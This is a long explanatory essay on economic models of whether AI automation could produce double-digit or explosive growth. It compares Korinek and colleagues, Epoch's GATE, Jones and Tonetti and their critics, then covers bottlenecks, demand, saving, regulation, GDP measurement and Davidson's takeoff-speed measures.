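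Growth also depends on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work without a person, and no new tasks appear for the people it displaces. If people did all of this work with AI's help, the gain in output per worker would be more than a third smaller under the paper's first-order equations. When AI does a task alone, the economy can do more of it by adding computers, and the worker is free to do something else. Not every displaced worker finds other work quickly, and unemployment in this scenario reaches 11.9 percent.

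The model's most generous assumption is that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rent that machines earn. By a rough accounting, GDP ends up 28 log points higher than it would have been without AI. Extra capital adds about 20 points and higher productivity about 13, while unemployment subtracts about 5. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital. They defend the assumption by arguing that most of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can finish in a year or two.

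If capital is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, a stock 56 percent larger means extra capital worth about two years of GDP, nearly all of it built in three and a half years. Ordinary US private investment over that time is about 0.6 years of GDP, so the country would have to invest roughly four times as much as usual. Foreigners can provide part of the money in the model, but people would still have to build the data centres and power stations without robots. The scenario is a good argument that double-digit growth doesn't require machines to do physical work, but a much weaker argument that such growth could happen by 2030.

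In the extreme scenario, a little more than doubling productivity in half of cognitive work yields a gain of 32 percent, while Jones estimates a gain of only 19 percent from replacing all of it. The scenario's gain is larger because it uses a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.2, lets the capital stock grow, and lets many of the displaced workers find other jobs. With σ at 0.5 but no adjustment of capital or workers, making the same 18 percent of the economy's costs infinitely productive would raise output by 22 percent.

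Growth in the scenario couldn't continue at this pace for long. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which account for 62 percent of employment. Even if AI became infinitely productive at all of that work, and workers and capital fully adjusted, output would rise only about sevenfold, which is enough for 14 years of growth at 15 percent. Korinek and colleagues end the scenario in 2030 largely because rapid advances in robotics might change the outlook after that.

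### When investors see automation coming

Korinek and colleagues assume how AI will progress in each of their scenarios, whereas in Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, progress depends on how much the economy invests. Part of each year's output pays for chips, data centres and research on hardware and software, which provide computing power for training and running AI. More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running it adds digital workers for the tasks it can already do. Both raise output, so the economy can invest more the next year.

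The model assumes a single planner that divides output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each level of automation needs, so it can invest years before the investment pays off. This removes some of the delay that would hold back growth in a real economy, where investors don't know when AI will be able to do a given job. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and lets it learn from results. According to the paper, this should reduce investment and slow automation.

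Other features of *GATE* hold growth back. Building up capital quickly costs more than building it slowly. Users can add an input in fixed supply, such as land, and can limit how efficient hardware becomes. The model also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, so it omits the 2 percent growth that economists take for granted.

*GATE* is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter, since users can change σ, the cost of fast investment and the computing power that full automation needs. Its main weakness for studying partial automation is that it puts all tasks on a single scale, without distinguishing manual from cognitive ones, so it can't directly represent an economy in which AI does nearly all office work while people still do nearly all repairs.

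### Three long-run futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate automation over a much longer period. In their model, new ideas make machines better at every task, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They compare three assumptions about the tasks hardest to automate.

In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Output keeps rising as machines take over the other 97 percent, but growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Machines become so cheap that capital's share of income falls to zero.

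In another scenario, machines take over every task by a definite date. Capital then receives all income, and growth explodes because machines build more and better machines without human labour.

In the baseline version, the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Machines can't do the last task at all, and they are very bad at the tasks close to it. Capital's share of income stays roughly where it is now, at a little under 40 percent.

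Each version has two settings for how fast machines improve. In the slower one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US private business. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. These are the March 2026 figures. The newest results come from slides Jones presented in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

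| Machines improve as in the computer industry | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2040 compared with the old trend | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Income in 2050 compared with the old trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

At the slower pace, growth in the March draft reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. That income figure is 19 percent in the January draft and 15 percent in the May slides. The three versions look almost identical for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes no visible difference in this century.

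At the faster pace, growth reaches double digits between 2030 and 2040, long before machines do everything. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.7 percent, when actual US growth was closer to 2 percent, so its dates are better read as years since AI broke with past trends. If the break came in 2026, growth would reach 13 percent around 2046.

### Why growth can be very high although people never leave

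In the baseline version, people always do some tasks, yet growth can become extremely high. The tasks people do limit output only as long as the amount done of each stays the same. If machines take over half of these tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on the other half, with twice as many people on each task. If the machines' tasks expand too, output doubles even with σ at zero, and it rises 2.7-fold with σ at 0.3 and fourfold with σ at 0.5. The same gain follows each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks, so output can keep growing without a ceiling.

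Jones and Tonetti's equations turn this into a rule. As long as capital's share of income is stable:

growth = general progress + improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)

x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It has been about 2 percent in US private business. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, there is no general progress, and σ is 0.3, then 10 percent growth requires an x of about 6 percent and 30 percent growth requires about 18 percent. If σ is 0.5 instead, the required values are about 4.5 and 13 percent.

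So explosive growth would require automation to be roughly six to ten times as fast as in the past, but it would not require automating everything. After ten years of automation at 18 percent a year, people would still do about a sixth of the tasks they do today. Under the same rule, the growth from a given amount of automation depends on how quickly it happens. If machines take over 40 percent of today's human tasks and σ is 0.3, output about doubles. At the historical pace, this would take 30 years and bring growth of about 2.4 percent a year. If it took five years, growth would be nearly 16 percent a year.

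Whether automation keeps going at such a pace depends on the feedback from output to research. Jones and Tonetti summarise its strength in a number called Φ (phi). If research input rises by 1 percent, output per person eventually rises by Φ percent. Research budgets grow with output, which raises output again by Φ² percent, and so on. When Φ is below 1, these rounds add up to a steady long-run growth rate:

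growth = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the March draft, Φ is 0.95 for private business and n is 1 percent, so output per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year, although people still do some of the work. When machines improve as they have in computing, Φ is 2.06. The rounds then get larger instead of smaller, and growth explodes.

The 19 percent figure is uncertain because it is highly sensitive to Φ and population growth. It would be 9 percent with Φ at 0.90 and 32 percent with Φ at 0.97. It would be about 6 percent if the population grew by 0.33 percent a year, the rate Korinek and colleagues use for the US labour force. An economy with Φ close to 1 also approaches its long-run growth rate extremely slowly, so growth in the simulation is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

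Φ is calculated with the same economy-wide returns to research, one third, that are too low for automated research alone to sustain growth. Φ is still near 1 because a new idea improves machines several times as much as it improves people, and better machines take over more human tasks in research and production at the same time.

### What the critics say the model leaves out

Coey (2026) responds to the January draft's small numbers in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey considers the model very reasonable for explaining past growth but finds nothing specific to AI in it. A growth economist ten years ago would have recognized its building blocks.

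One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, while real companies would have a strong incentive to focus research on the tasks that hold everything else back, because those are the most expensive. The objection is serious, but companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their attempts to replace expensive workers. This incentive would raise growth further only if AI made such research more successful, or if bottlenecks became so valuable that companies put much more effort into them.

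Coey also notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. In the model, better AI software is one more idea that makes tractors and computers slightly better. The model also doesn't allow AI to change how research works. Its estimates of how quickly ideas become harder to find are based on data from decades of human research, but AI may be better than people at combining earlier results and choosing what to test.

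Another proposal is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti's machines can already replace people completely at a task and multiply through investment, so this would change the model less than it might seem. But digital workers could learn many jobs at once, which would make x jump, whereas the model's machines move through the tasks in a fixed order.

The model may also be wrong about tasks that people and machines do together. If an electrician with an AI assistant rewires a building twice as fast, the weak link gets stronger even though nobody has automated it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year at the tasks they keep. With better tools, that figure could be much higher, and so could growth in the version of the model where some tasks are never automated. Coey admits that such extensions are far easier to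 suggest than to model.

The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the higher growth figures for later years. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent in 2040, compared with Jones's 13 percent. It attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blog predicts this will happen around the end of this decade, and interprets Jones and Tonetti's slower setting as implying the 2040s or later. It argues that robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering.

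With σ at 0.2, the value the blog reports for the newest version, 30 percent growth would require machines to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. A robot that could learn any manual job would make that rate possible. But the robots with the best records so far have each done only one or two jobs, and there is little time left before 2030. As Bayesian Investor says, the forecast is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model. But instead of using their evidence on past automation, it relies on an expectation about robots that has little direct evidence yet.

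Those who argue for fast growth and those who argue for slow growth therefore agree that bottlenecks exist, even though their estimates differ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, likewise describes Jones and Tonetti as differing from Davidson and colleagues over how fast machines take over tasks, rather than over whether bottlenecks exist.

### A burst of growth or lasting growth

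If some tasks stay human forever, fast growth has to end. The next table gives a rough upper limit on how long it could last, assuming that machines become infinitely productive at everything else, workers move freely, and capital keeps up.

| Share of today's human work that people keep | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 (σ = 0.5) | Years of 10% growth, σ = 0.3 (σ = 0.5) | Years of 30% growth, σ = 0.3 (σ = 0.5) |
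|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times (4 times) | 10 (15) | 4 (5) |
| 20% | 10 times (25 times) | 24 (34) | 9 (12) |
| 5% | 72 times (400 times) | 45 (63) | 16 (23) |
| 1% | 720 times (10,000 times) | 69 (97) | 25 (35) |

Automating half of today's human work is enough for about a decade of double-digit growth, but only four or five years of explosive growth. If people keep 1 percent of the work instead of 5 percent, explosive growth could last nine to twelve years longer.

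Slow adjustment would shorten all of these periods. With σ at 0.3 and labour's share of income at 60 percent, automating half of human work would raise output by only 17 percent if displaced workers never found other work and the capital stock stayed fixed. That is less than two years of growth at 10 percent a year.

After the burst, growth would fall below today's rate. Past growth came largely from machines taking over more tasks, and by then there would be no more tasks for them to take. In Jones and Tonetti's version with permanent human tasks, growth ends up at 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of today's rate, though people would be many times richer than they are now.

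Machines can keep taking over part of the remaining human work indefinitely without ever finishing, as in the baseline version. For high growth to last, they have to take over a similar fraction at each step, however difficult the remaining work has become. At 18 percent a year, people would do about a sixth of today's tasks after ten years, a fortieth after twenty and less than a two-hundredth after thirty. Within a generation, this would be hard to distinguish from full automation.

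## Limits that would remain if AI could do every task

Even if AI and robots could do every task, the economy would grow quickly only if firms used them and someone bought what they made. Benjamin Moll, who has bet against explosive growth, and Alex Imas make this argument in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They believe AI's abilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

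Moll and Imas have no quarrel with growth theory. They note that an ordinary textbook model with innocent-looking numbers produces a growth explosion once machines can replace labour. But they argue that such models quietly make five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of moving their money to things that need people or scarce materials.
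- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber attacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The five assumptions aren't independent, because AI that automated research would also find faster ways to automate everything else. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would therefore be higher than the one-third that independence would imply. Very high growth also doesn't need all five. Binder's fully automated economy grows explosively with the production methods of 2017, without any new research.

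Automated research may also take a long time to affect output. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that machines can overcome bottlenecks if they take over new tasks fast enough. But if the feedback from research is only just strong enough to cause explosive growth, the effect may take many decades to appear.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent. Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to growth of 30 percent a year in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report. At that rate, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on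 the edge of starvation.

Davidson replies that economists in 1600 could have dismissed growth of 3 percent a year in the same way, because it would have squeezed centuries of progress into a decade. They would have been wrong, so difficulty imagining a future is weak evidence against it. A critic could make a better objection by naming something that would stop growth and estimating how much growth it would still allow.

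Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth from AI and found that none decisively rules it out and that many lack numbers. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

### Old equipment, laws and licences

Benjamin Jones doubts that an economy could replace its equipment fast enough to double productivity every two and a half years. The move from horses to aeroplanes required many airports and left few stables in use. Another change on that scale would also need new infrastructure and make much of the old worthless.

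However, a fast-growing economy can leave old equipment in place while it builds more. After five years of growth at 30 percent a year, equipment from before the boom would make up only about a quarter of the total, even if nobody had scrapped any. Replacing it early would add to investment costs, but expansion would cost much more.

Political resistance may be harder to overcome. Airlines and pilots would try to block an invention that made them obsolete, and Jones points out that governments struggle to protect displaced workers even at today's pace of change. Most of the world's population lives in countries where consumption is at least five times lower than in the richest ones, even though the technology to raise it already exists.

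Laws can also reserve work for people. Davidson expects AI to do most of the work in such cases, while a qualified person gives legal approval. If a doctor now spends 20 minutes on a case and could responsibly approve an AI's plan in two, the same number of doctors could handle ten times as many cases. A law that required the doctor to repeat the whole examination would limit output much more than one that required only approval.

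Davidson also expects places with strict rules to copy more permissive ones that prosper. The poor countries in Jones's example show that such copying can take generations. But the world economy could grow very fast even if only some countries allowed full automation. If countries that produce 90 percent of world output banned it and grew by 2 percent a year while the rest grew by 30 percent, world growth would be 4.8 percent at first and pass 10 percent after a little more than five years. If the countries that allowed full automation produced only 1 percent of world output at first, passing 10 percent would take about 15 years.

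This arithmetic supports Erdil and Besiroglu's view that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global coordination and perhaps control over many scattered developers. A small country is an important exception. Even if it imposed no restrictions, it would still need chips, ore and machine tools from abroad, so a few governments could limit its growth by refusing to export them.

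A law's effect on growth also depends on what it regulates. A rule that every school must have human teachers does not affect the production of machines, but slow permits for mines, power lines and factories affect every round of machines building machines. National rules are therefore more likely to delay very high growth than to block it permanently, and the longest delays would come from rules on heavy industry.

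### Buyers who want a person

Benjamin Jones illustrates Baumol's cost disease with an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with one combine harvester. Corn became cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. If AI made legal advice and cars as cheap as corn, people would have money left for other things, and growth would depend on how fast the supply of those things could increase.

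Imas expects much of this money to go to the "relational sector" (a term from *What will be scarce?*), where the person who provides a good or service is part of its value. A patient may want a nurse who cares, and an audience may want to watch a living pianist. Machines might be able to do the same tasks, but buyers would not regard the result as the same product. Imas compares the shift to this sector with the earlier one that moved 40 percent of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices.

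Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that as an economy gets richer, people can afford to have someone pour their coffee, even though machines can already do it. Its example is a Starbucks barista in Washington who earned $17.47 an hour, compared with average pay of $2 to $3 an hour in India. The example is only weak evidence that customers want a person to pour their coffee, because baristas also clean the shop, deal with complaints and fix the machine.

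Erdil and Besiroglu think that people who make this objection often don't seriously consider an AI that can flexibly replace workers. Such an AI could teach with endless patience or keep someone company all night, and some buyers would prefer it. Buyers may also want a person for only part of a service. A patient who insists on a nurse at the bedside probably doesn't mind if machines run the laboratory and order the medicine.

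How much these preferences slow growth depends on the share of spending that goes to human services. The next table weights each kind of output by its share of spending, with human services assumed to grow by 1 percent a year.

| Share of spending on human services | GDP growth if everything else grows 15% | 30% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 56.5% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 15.5% | 38.0% |
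| 75% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 8.4% |

GDP growth stays in double digits until human services take up about 69 percent of spending, if everything else grows by 30 percent a year. Explosive growth is harder to sustain. If human services made up half of spending, it would require the rest of the economy to grow by 59 percent a year.

The assumption that human services grow 1 percent a year is too low for the years when displaced workers are moving into care, teaching and performance. If these jobs employ a tenth of all workers today and everyone else joins them over 20 years, human services grow by about 12 percent a year, provided the newcomers are as good at the work and people want that much more of it. If buyers insist on people for a tenth of today's human work, the formula for partial automation shows that output can still rise 27-fold in total with σ at 0.3, enough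 for about 12 years of explosive growth.

So a preference for services provided by people doesn't prevent a long period of very high growth, although it changes who works and where. It would become a lasting limit on GDP growth if people moved nearly all their spending to such services as they grew richer, as Imas's comparison with farming suggests they would. Nobody knows whether this would happen, because no society has been rich enough to test it.

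### Work that growth can do without

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo offers a way to tell which human work would hold growth back. *We Won't Be Missed* assumes that computers can do all the work the economy needs without human help, and that computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the supply of that work grows too or the work becomes infinitely valuable. He calls the rest supplementary, because output can grow without limit even if nobody does any more of it. Keeping power stations running is probably bottleneck work, while hand-made pottery is probably supplementary.

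In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. At first, the contributions of computers and people multiply each other. If output is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.4, doubling the computers raises output by only 32 percent, because people limit what the computers can achieve. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the two contributions add together instead. If computers then produce 90 percent of output, doubling them raises output by 90 percent. In the long run, the economy grows as fast as computing power.

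People still have jobs in this economy. They can even do bottleneck work, because every hour they work frees some computing power for other uses. But their pay is limited by the value of the computing power they save. If a computer can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5, nobody has a reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than $5 for the same work.

In *Discussion* (2026), Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian commend Restrepo for giving an economic definition of AI with general human abilities, and they draw attention to how wages adjust. Wages change smoothly if a shortage of computing power slows the spread of AI, but if firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting for AI to become able to do the work, wages change abruptly when it does. Thompson and colleagues also single out the automation of science as an extension that may matter a great deal for growth.

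Restrepo's conclusion is convincing if computers can do all bottleneck work. But if people wanted human company or care so much that no amount of other goods could replace it, this work would be a bottleneck that machines could never take over. So Restrepo and Imas disagree only if such services are essential.

Music suggests that many human services can be replaced. Recordings replaced most live performance in daily life, although many listeners would prefer a live band. Looking after a small child may be harder to replace. If most human services are like music, the people who provide them can keep their jobs without slowing growth.

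The theory also doesn't determine the growth rate. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has been growing by about 130 percent a year, but it can outpace the rest of the economy only while chips remain a small part of spending. After that, growth in computing power depends on how fast chips improve and what share of output the economy invests.

### Who saves and who buys

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whose paper *Saving for the Machines* came out in November 2026, has estimated how much saving affects growth. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports two simulations with the same technology. Growth reaches 11.7 percent a year when households choose how much to save in their own best interest, but 2.2 percent when saving stays at 23 percent, the model's figure for the United States in 2025.

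By a rough calculation, an economy that invests 23 percent of its output can grow by only 1.6 percent a year, given the capital-to-output ratio and depreciation rate in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. To grow by 11.7 percent a year, it would have to invest 58 percent of its output, unless new machines produced much more for their price.

Households in the model save more mainly because automation raises capital's share of income. They also earn more on their savings, as the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when the automation shock arrives. People who can freely choose how much to save would probably respond to such returns, but many households save out of habit or have nothing left to save. The simulation in which everyone saves the optimal amount is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

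Erdil and Besiroglu consider much lower saving sufficient for explosive growth. In their model, machines replace workers everywhere, technology stands still, and output grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves, and an AI worker is enough computing equipment and electricity to do the work of one average American. At the estimated cost of $15,000 per AI worker, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough. At $69,000, the economy would have to save 58 percent.

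The estimate treats an AI worker as little more than a computer that matches the efficiency of the human brain, so it may leave out much of the cost of robot bodies. It also assumes that equipment wears out slowly compared with growth of 30 percent a year. If machines lost a fifth of their value each year, as fast-ageing chips might, the required saving rate would rise from 20 percent to about a third, still far below 58 percent. The two results differ mainly because each dollar invested returns much more when cheap AI workers can do everything.

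Automation could also reduce saving. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the young save out of their wages. When machines push wages down, saving can fall, so that the stock of capital shrinks and the economy gets poorer. A government could counter this by investing on behalf of the young.

Imas also describes how output could collapse from lack of demand. In this scenario, workers who lose their wages stop buying, and the machine owners who now receive most of the income already have everything they want. Firms then cut production and investment, even though they could produce more than ever.

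Governments have the means to prevent this. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, EconoTimes reports, households without savings lose the equivalent of two fifths to two thirds of their consumption to automation. Keeping their consumption on its earlier trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP, and an economy growing by 11.7 percent a year adds more than that in two years. But payments to these households would compete with investment at first, because output that people consume can't be invested in new machines.

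The Foundation for American Innovation raises a different worry about investment. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption, profits would collapse and the economy would end up with the equivalent of China's ghost cities. This could easily happen to private investors who misjudged demand. It's less of an obstacle if rivalry between countries keeps investment high, as Binder expects.

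Most studies of AI and growth focus on how much more the economy could produce, and few consider demand, or what people would use the output for. Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that growth reflects how well an economy meets human needs and wants. The blogger Noah Smith wonders in *Roundup #80* (Noahpinion) whether people in rich countries are becoming satisfied. This might explain why one group of AI experts expected growth of only 5.3 percent even in its most optimistic scenario.

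Davidson argues that consumption still has a lot of room to grow. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 percent. Davidson says this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, which is hard to believe if eight billion people are to have large houses and fly whenever they like. Rich people also spend part of their money on servants and on homes in places where few others can live. Still, the example makes it unlikely that world growth would stop soon because people had run out of things to want.

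It matters more whether people have the money to act on those wants, and whether investors will pay for the machines first. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the industry expects global AI investment to rise from $500 billion to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, which would still be only around 3 percent of world output. If saving and investment stayed near today's levels, they could hold growth to ordinary rates for years after machines could do every task, unless those machines were very cheap. Because returns would be high, this limit would more likely delay rapid growth than prevent it permanently.

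### Damage from cyber attacks

Cyberattacks would matter more in an economy that ran on computers, but the costs estimated so far are small compared with the growth rates in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI will raise cyber costs worldwide by 20 percent, or $100 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of world output. The same blog's *Numbers, numbers, numbers* cites a forecast that spending on cyber insurance will almost double by 2030, and suggests that cyber costs in general might very roughly double too. The added cost would still be less than half a percent of world output.

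Costs on this scale wouldn't reduce growth from double digits to single digits. To lower growth from 10 to 9 percent a year for a decade, the damage from attacks would have to increase by about 1 percent of output every year, until it destroyed roughly a tenth of all output.

A rare disaster could do far more harm than these averages suggest. In the weak-link model with σ at 0.3, losing nine tenths of an input that makes up only 2 percent of costs cuts output by half until someone restores the input or finds a way around the loss. An attack that disabled a power grid for months could therefore cause losses much larger than the grid's share of GDP. Repairs would restore much of the output, so even a severe attack would more likely interrupt fast growth than end it, unless attackers could strike again faster than defenders learned to stop them.

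### Land, energy and materials

The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris on another century of growth at 3.5 percent a year. Output would be about 30 times as large, and Morris says the kinds of resources people now use are too scarce to produce that much. At 30 percent a year, the world would reach the same point in 13 years, so it would have much less time to find substitutes, though it would also have far more machines to help find them.

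By a rough estimate, limits on energy could end explosive growth within a few decades, though they would not prevent it from starting. Energy use today equals less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the earth's surface. If it grew by 30 percent a year along with output, it would reach 1 percent of that sunlight after about 15 years and all of it after about 32. At 10 percent a year, this would take about 41 and 89 years. Better efficiency would postpone these limits, but shortages of suitable land or metal could constrain growth earlier.

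Inputs in fixed supply would slow growth before then, unless better technology made up for the limited supply. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that it could, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the returns to research.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this estimate won't stay constant when AI multiplies the number of researchers, and expects the returns to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough. It adds that the models predict explosive growth only because they assume that more investment can supply nearly every input. If output grows even slightly less than proportionally with the number of machines, growth driven by machines alone must eventually fade. That is correct mathematically, but growth can stay very fast while the machine stock grows a thousandfold, as in the earlier example with a fixed amount of land.

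The essay also compares AI workers with migrant workers in Qatar, who are so numerous that one more adds little to output. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an additional worker adds little when equipment, housing and management don't also expand, and a fully automated economy could expand these along with its workforce.

Some things people want would stay scarce even with many more machines. Benjamin Jones gives the example of travel. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars wouldn't get anyone across town sooner and might worsen traffic. Faster trips would require inventing a faster way to travel. Houses by the sea are scarcer still, because building can't add much coastline. If people spent most of their income on such things, measured growth would slow in the same way as in the table on human services. Natural resources now receive only a small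 share of income, so these limits are a much stronger reason to expect very high growth to end one day than to think it can't start.

### What GDP records

Even if none of these limits prevented a boom, GDP might not reflect it. The philosopher and economist Philip Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can build more of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other.

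Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so they largely miss the benefit of an invention that nobody could buy the year before. A product that becomes extremely cheap may shrink as a share of spending just as people begin to use it heavily. If patients replaced a $150 doctor's visit with a $1 AI consultation, and statisticians treated the two as different products, measured output could fall even though everyone received the same care.

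Falling prices may already be limiting growth in the AI sector's revenue. A paper quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, estimates that the sector's output was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and is growing by 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Revenue is growing only moderately because the price of a given level of ability is falling almost as fast as the quantity is rising.

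When output grows this fast, measured GDP growth depends heavily on which prices statisticians use. Suppose such a sector makes up 0.8 percent of GDP, its output rises by 2,600 percent in a year and its revenue stays the same. If statisticians value the output at prices from the start of the year, it adds about 21 percentage points to GDP growth. At prices from the end of the year, it adds less than one point. US statisticians use an average of the two methods. In practice, they don't adjust AI services for quality in this way, and much of AI's output doesn't count as final output because firms buy it to make other products.

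Erdil and Besiroglu try to avoid the problem by defining explosive growth as growth measured by statistics at least as good as today's, including proper coverage of new products. Real statistical offices might not meet that standard if the economy doubled every two or three years. The wager on US growth in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) depends on the official figure for GDP per person, so the side betting on fast growth could lose even if living standards rose as quickly as it expects.

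## What the need for full automation implies for timelines and takeoff speed

If very high growth requires automating the last tasks, it will arrive later than AI that outperforms people at most work. The delay depends on how long it takes to automate the hardest tasks, which are probably physical. A developer can copy a program a million times in a day, but each robot needs motors, hands and a factory to build it.

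The wait also affects what growth looks like beforehand. Suppose that every year machines become infinitely productive at another tenth of the economy's work, measured by its cost, and that output would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. The weak-link formula then gives these rough growth rates:

| Year | Share of work machines have taken over by the end of the year | Growth that year, σ = 0.2 | Growth that year, σ = 0.5 |
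|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 6.8% | 22% |
| 7 | 70% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 8 | 80% | 12.9% | 53% |
| 9 | 90% | 21.3% | 104% |

With σ at 0.2, growth stays at about 5 or 6 percent for the first four years and doesn't reach double digits until the eighth. Growth of 5 or 6 percent would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is only slightly more than the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect. During those years, nobody could tell from GDP alone whether their forecast was coming true or growth was about to accelerate much further.

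With σ at 0.5, partial automation is enough for double-digit growth from the first year, and growth then climbs steadily. Growth would also speed up earlier with σ at 0.2 if displaced workers moved easily to the remaining tasks and investment kept up. So a long period of fairly ordinary growth followed by a steep rise requires both a low σ and an economy that adjusts slowly.

### How Davidson measures takeoff

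Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from AI with a modest economic effect to AI that can do nearly all work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, which accompanied the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, Tom Davidson distinguishes takeoff in AI's capabilities from takeoff in its impact. The takeoff in economic impact might begin when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output and end when AI has made growth roughly ten times as fast.

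Impact takeoff can be faster or slower than capability takeoff. If regulation kept capable AI out of most industries and governments relaxed the rules over several decades, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. If firms adopted advanced AI more quickly than weaker AI, impact could catch up with capability.

Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. "Readily" means firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritized them. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. If people write a billion e-mails a day, an AI that writes excellent e-mails doesn't count until enough copies can run to write more than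 a billion a day.

Cognitive tasks in this definition include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about which pipe to cut. But the measure reaches 100 percent when AI can make all such decisions, even if no robot can cut the pipe. If growth depends on automating the last physical tasks, a three-year takeoff by this measure could end long before growth accelerates.

Davidson's model allows for this. With equipment and technology held fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. Davidson therefore also measures how long growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. The five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5 percent in 1974.

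Another measure comes from Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson instead compares successive doubling times as a ratio. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. All five doublings of world output since 1913 had ratios below 2. In 2023, Davidson's best guess was that AI would produce a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, though he also found a ratio above 8 plausible.

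In the rough calculation above, weak links (a low σ) make takeoff look faster when measured by successive doublings of output, but slower when measured by the time growth takes to climb from 5 to 20 percent. With σ at 0.2, output first doubles after almost nine years and then again in little more than one, provided firms can build the machines that quickly. The ratio is about 7.5, a very fast takeoff. With σ at 0.5 and the same pace of automation, the first two doublings take 4.5 and 2.6 years, which is a slow takeoff. Yet growth takes about seven years to climb from 5 to 20 percent with σ at 0.2, and less than five with σ at 0.5.

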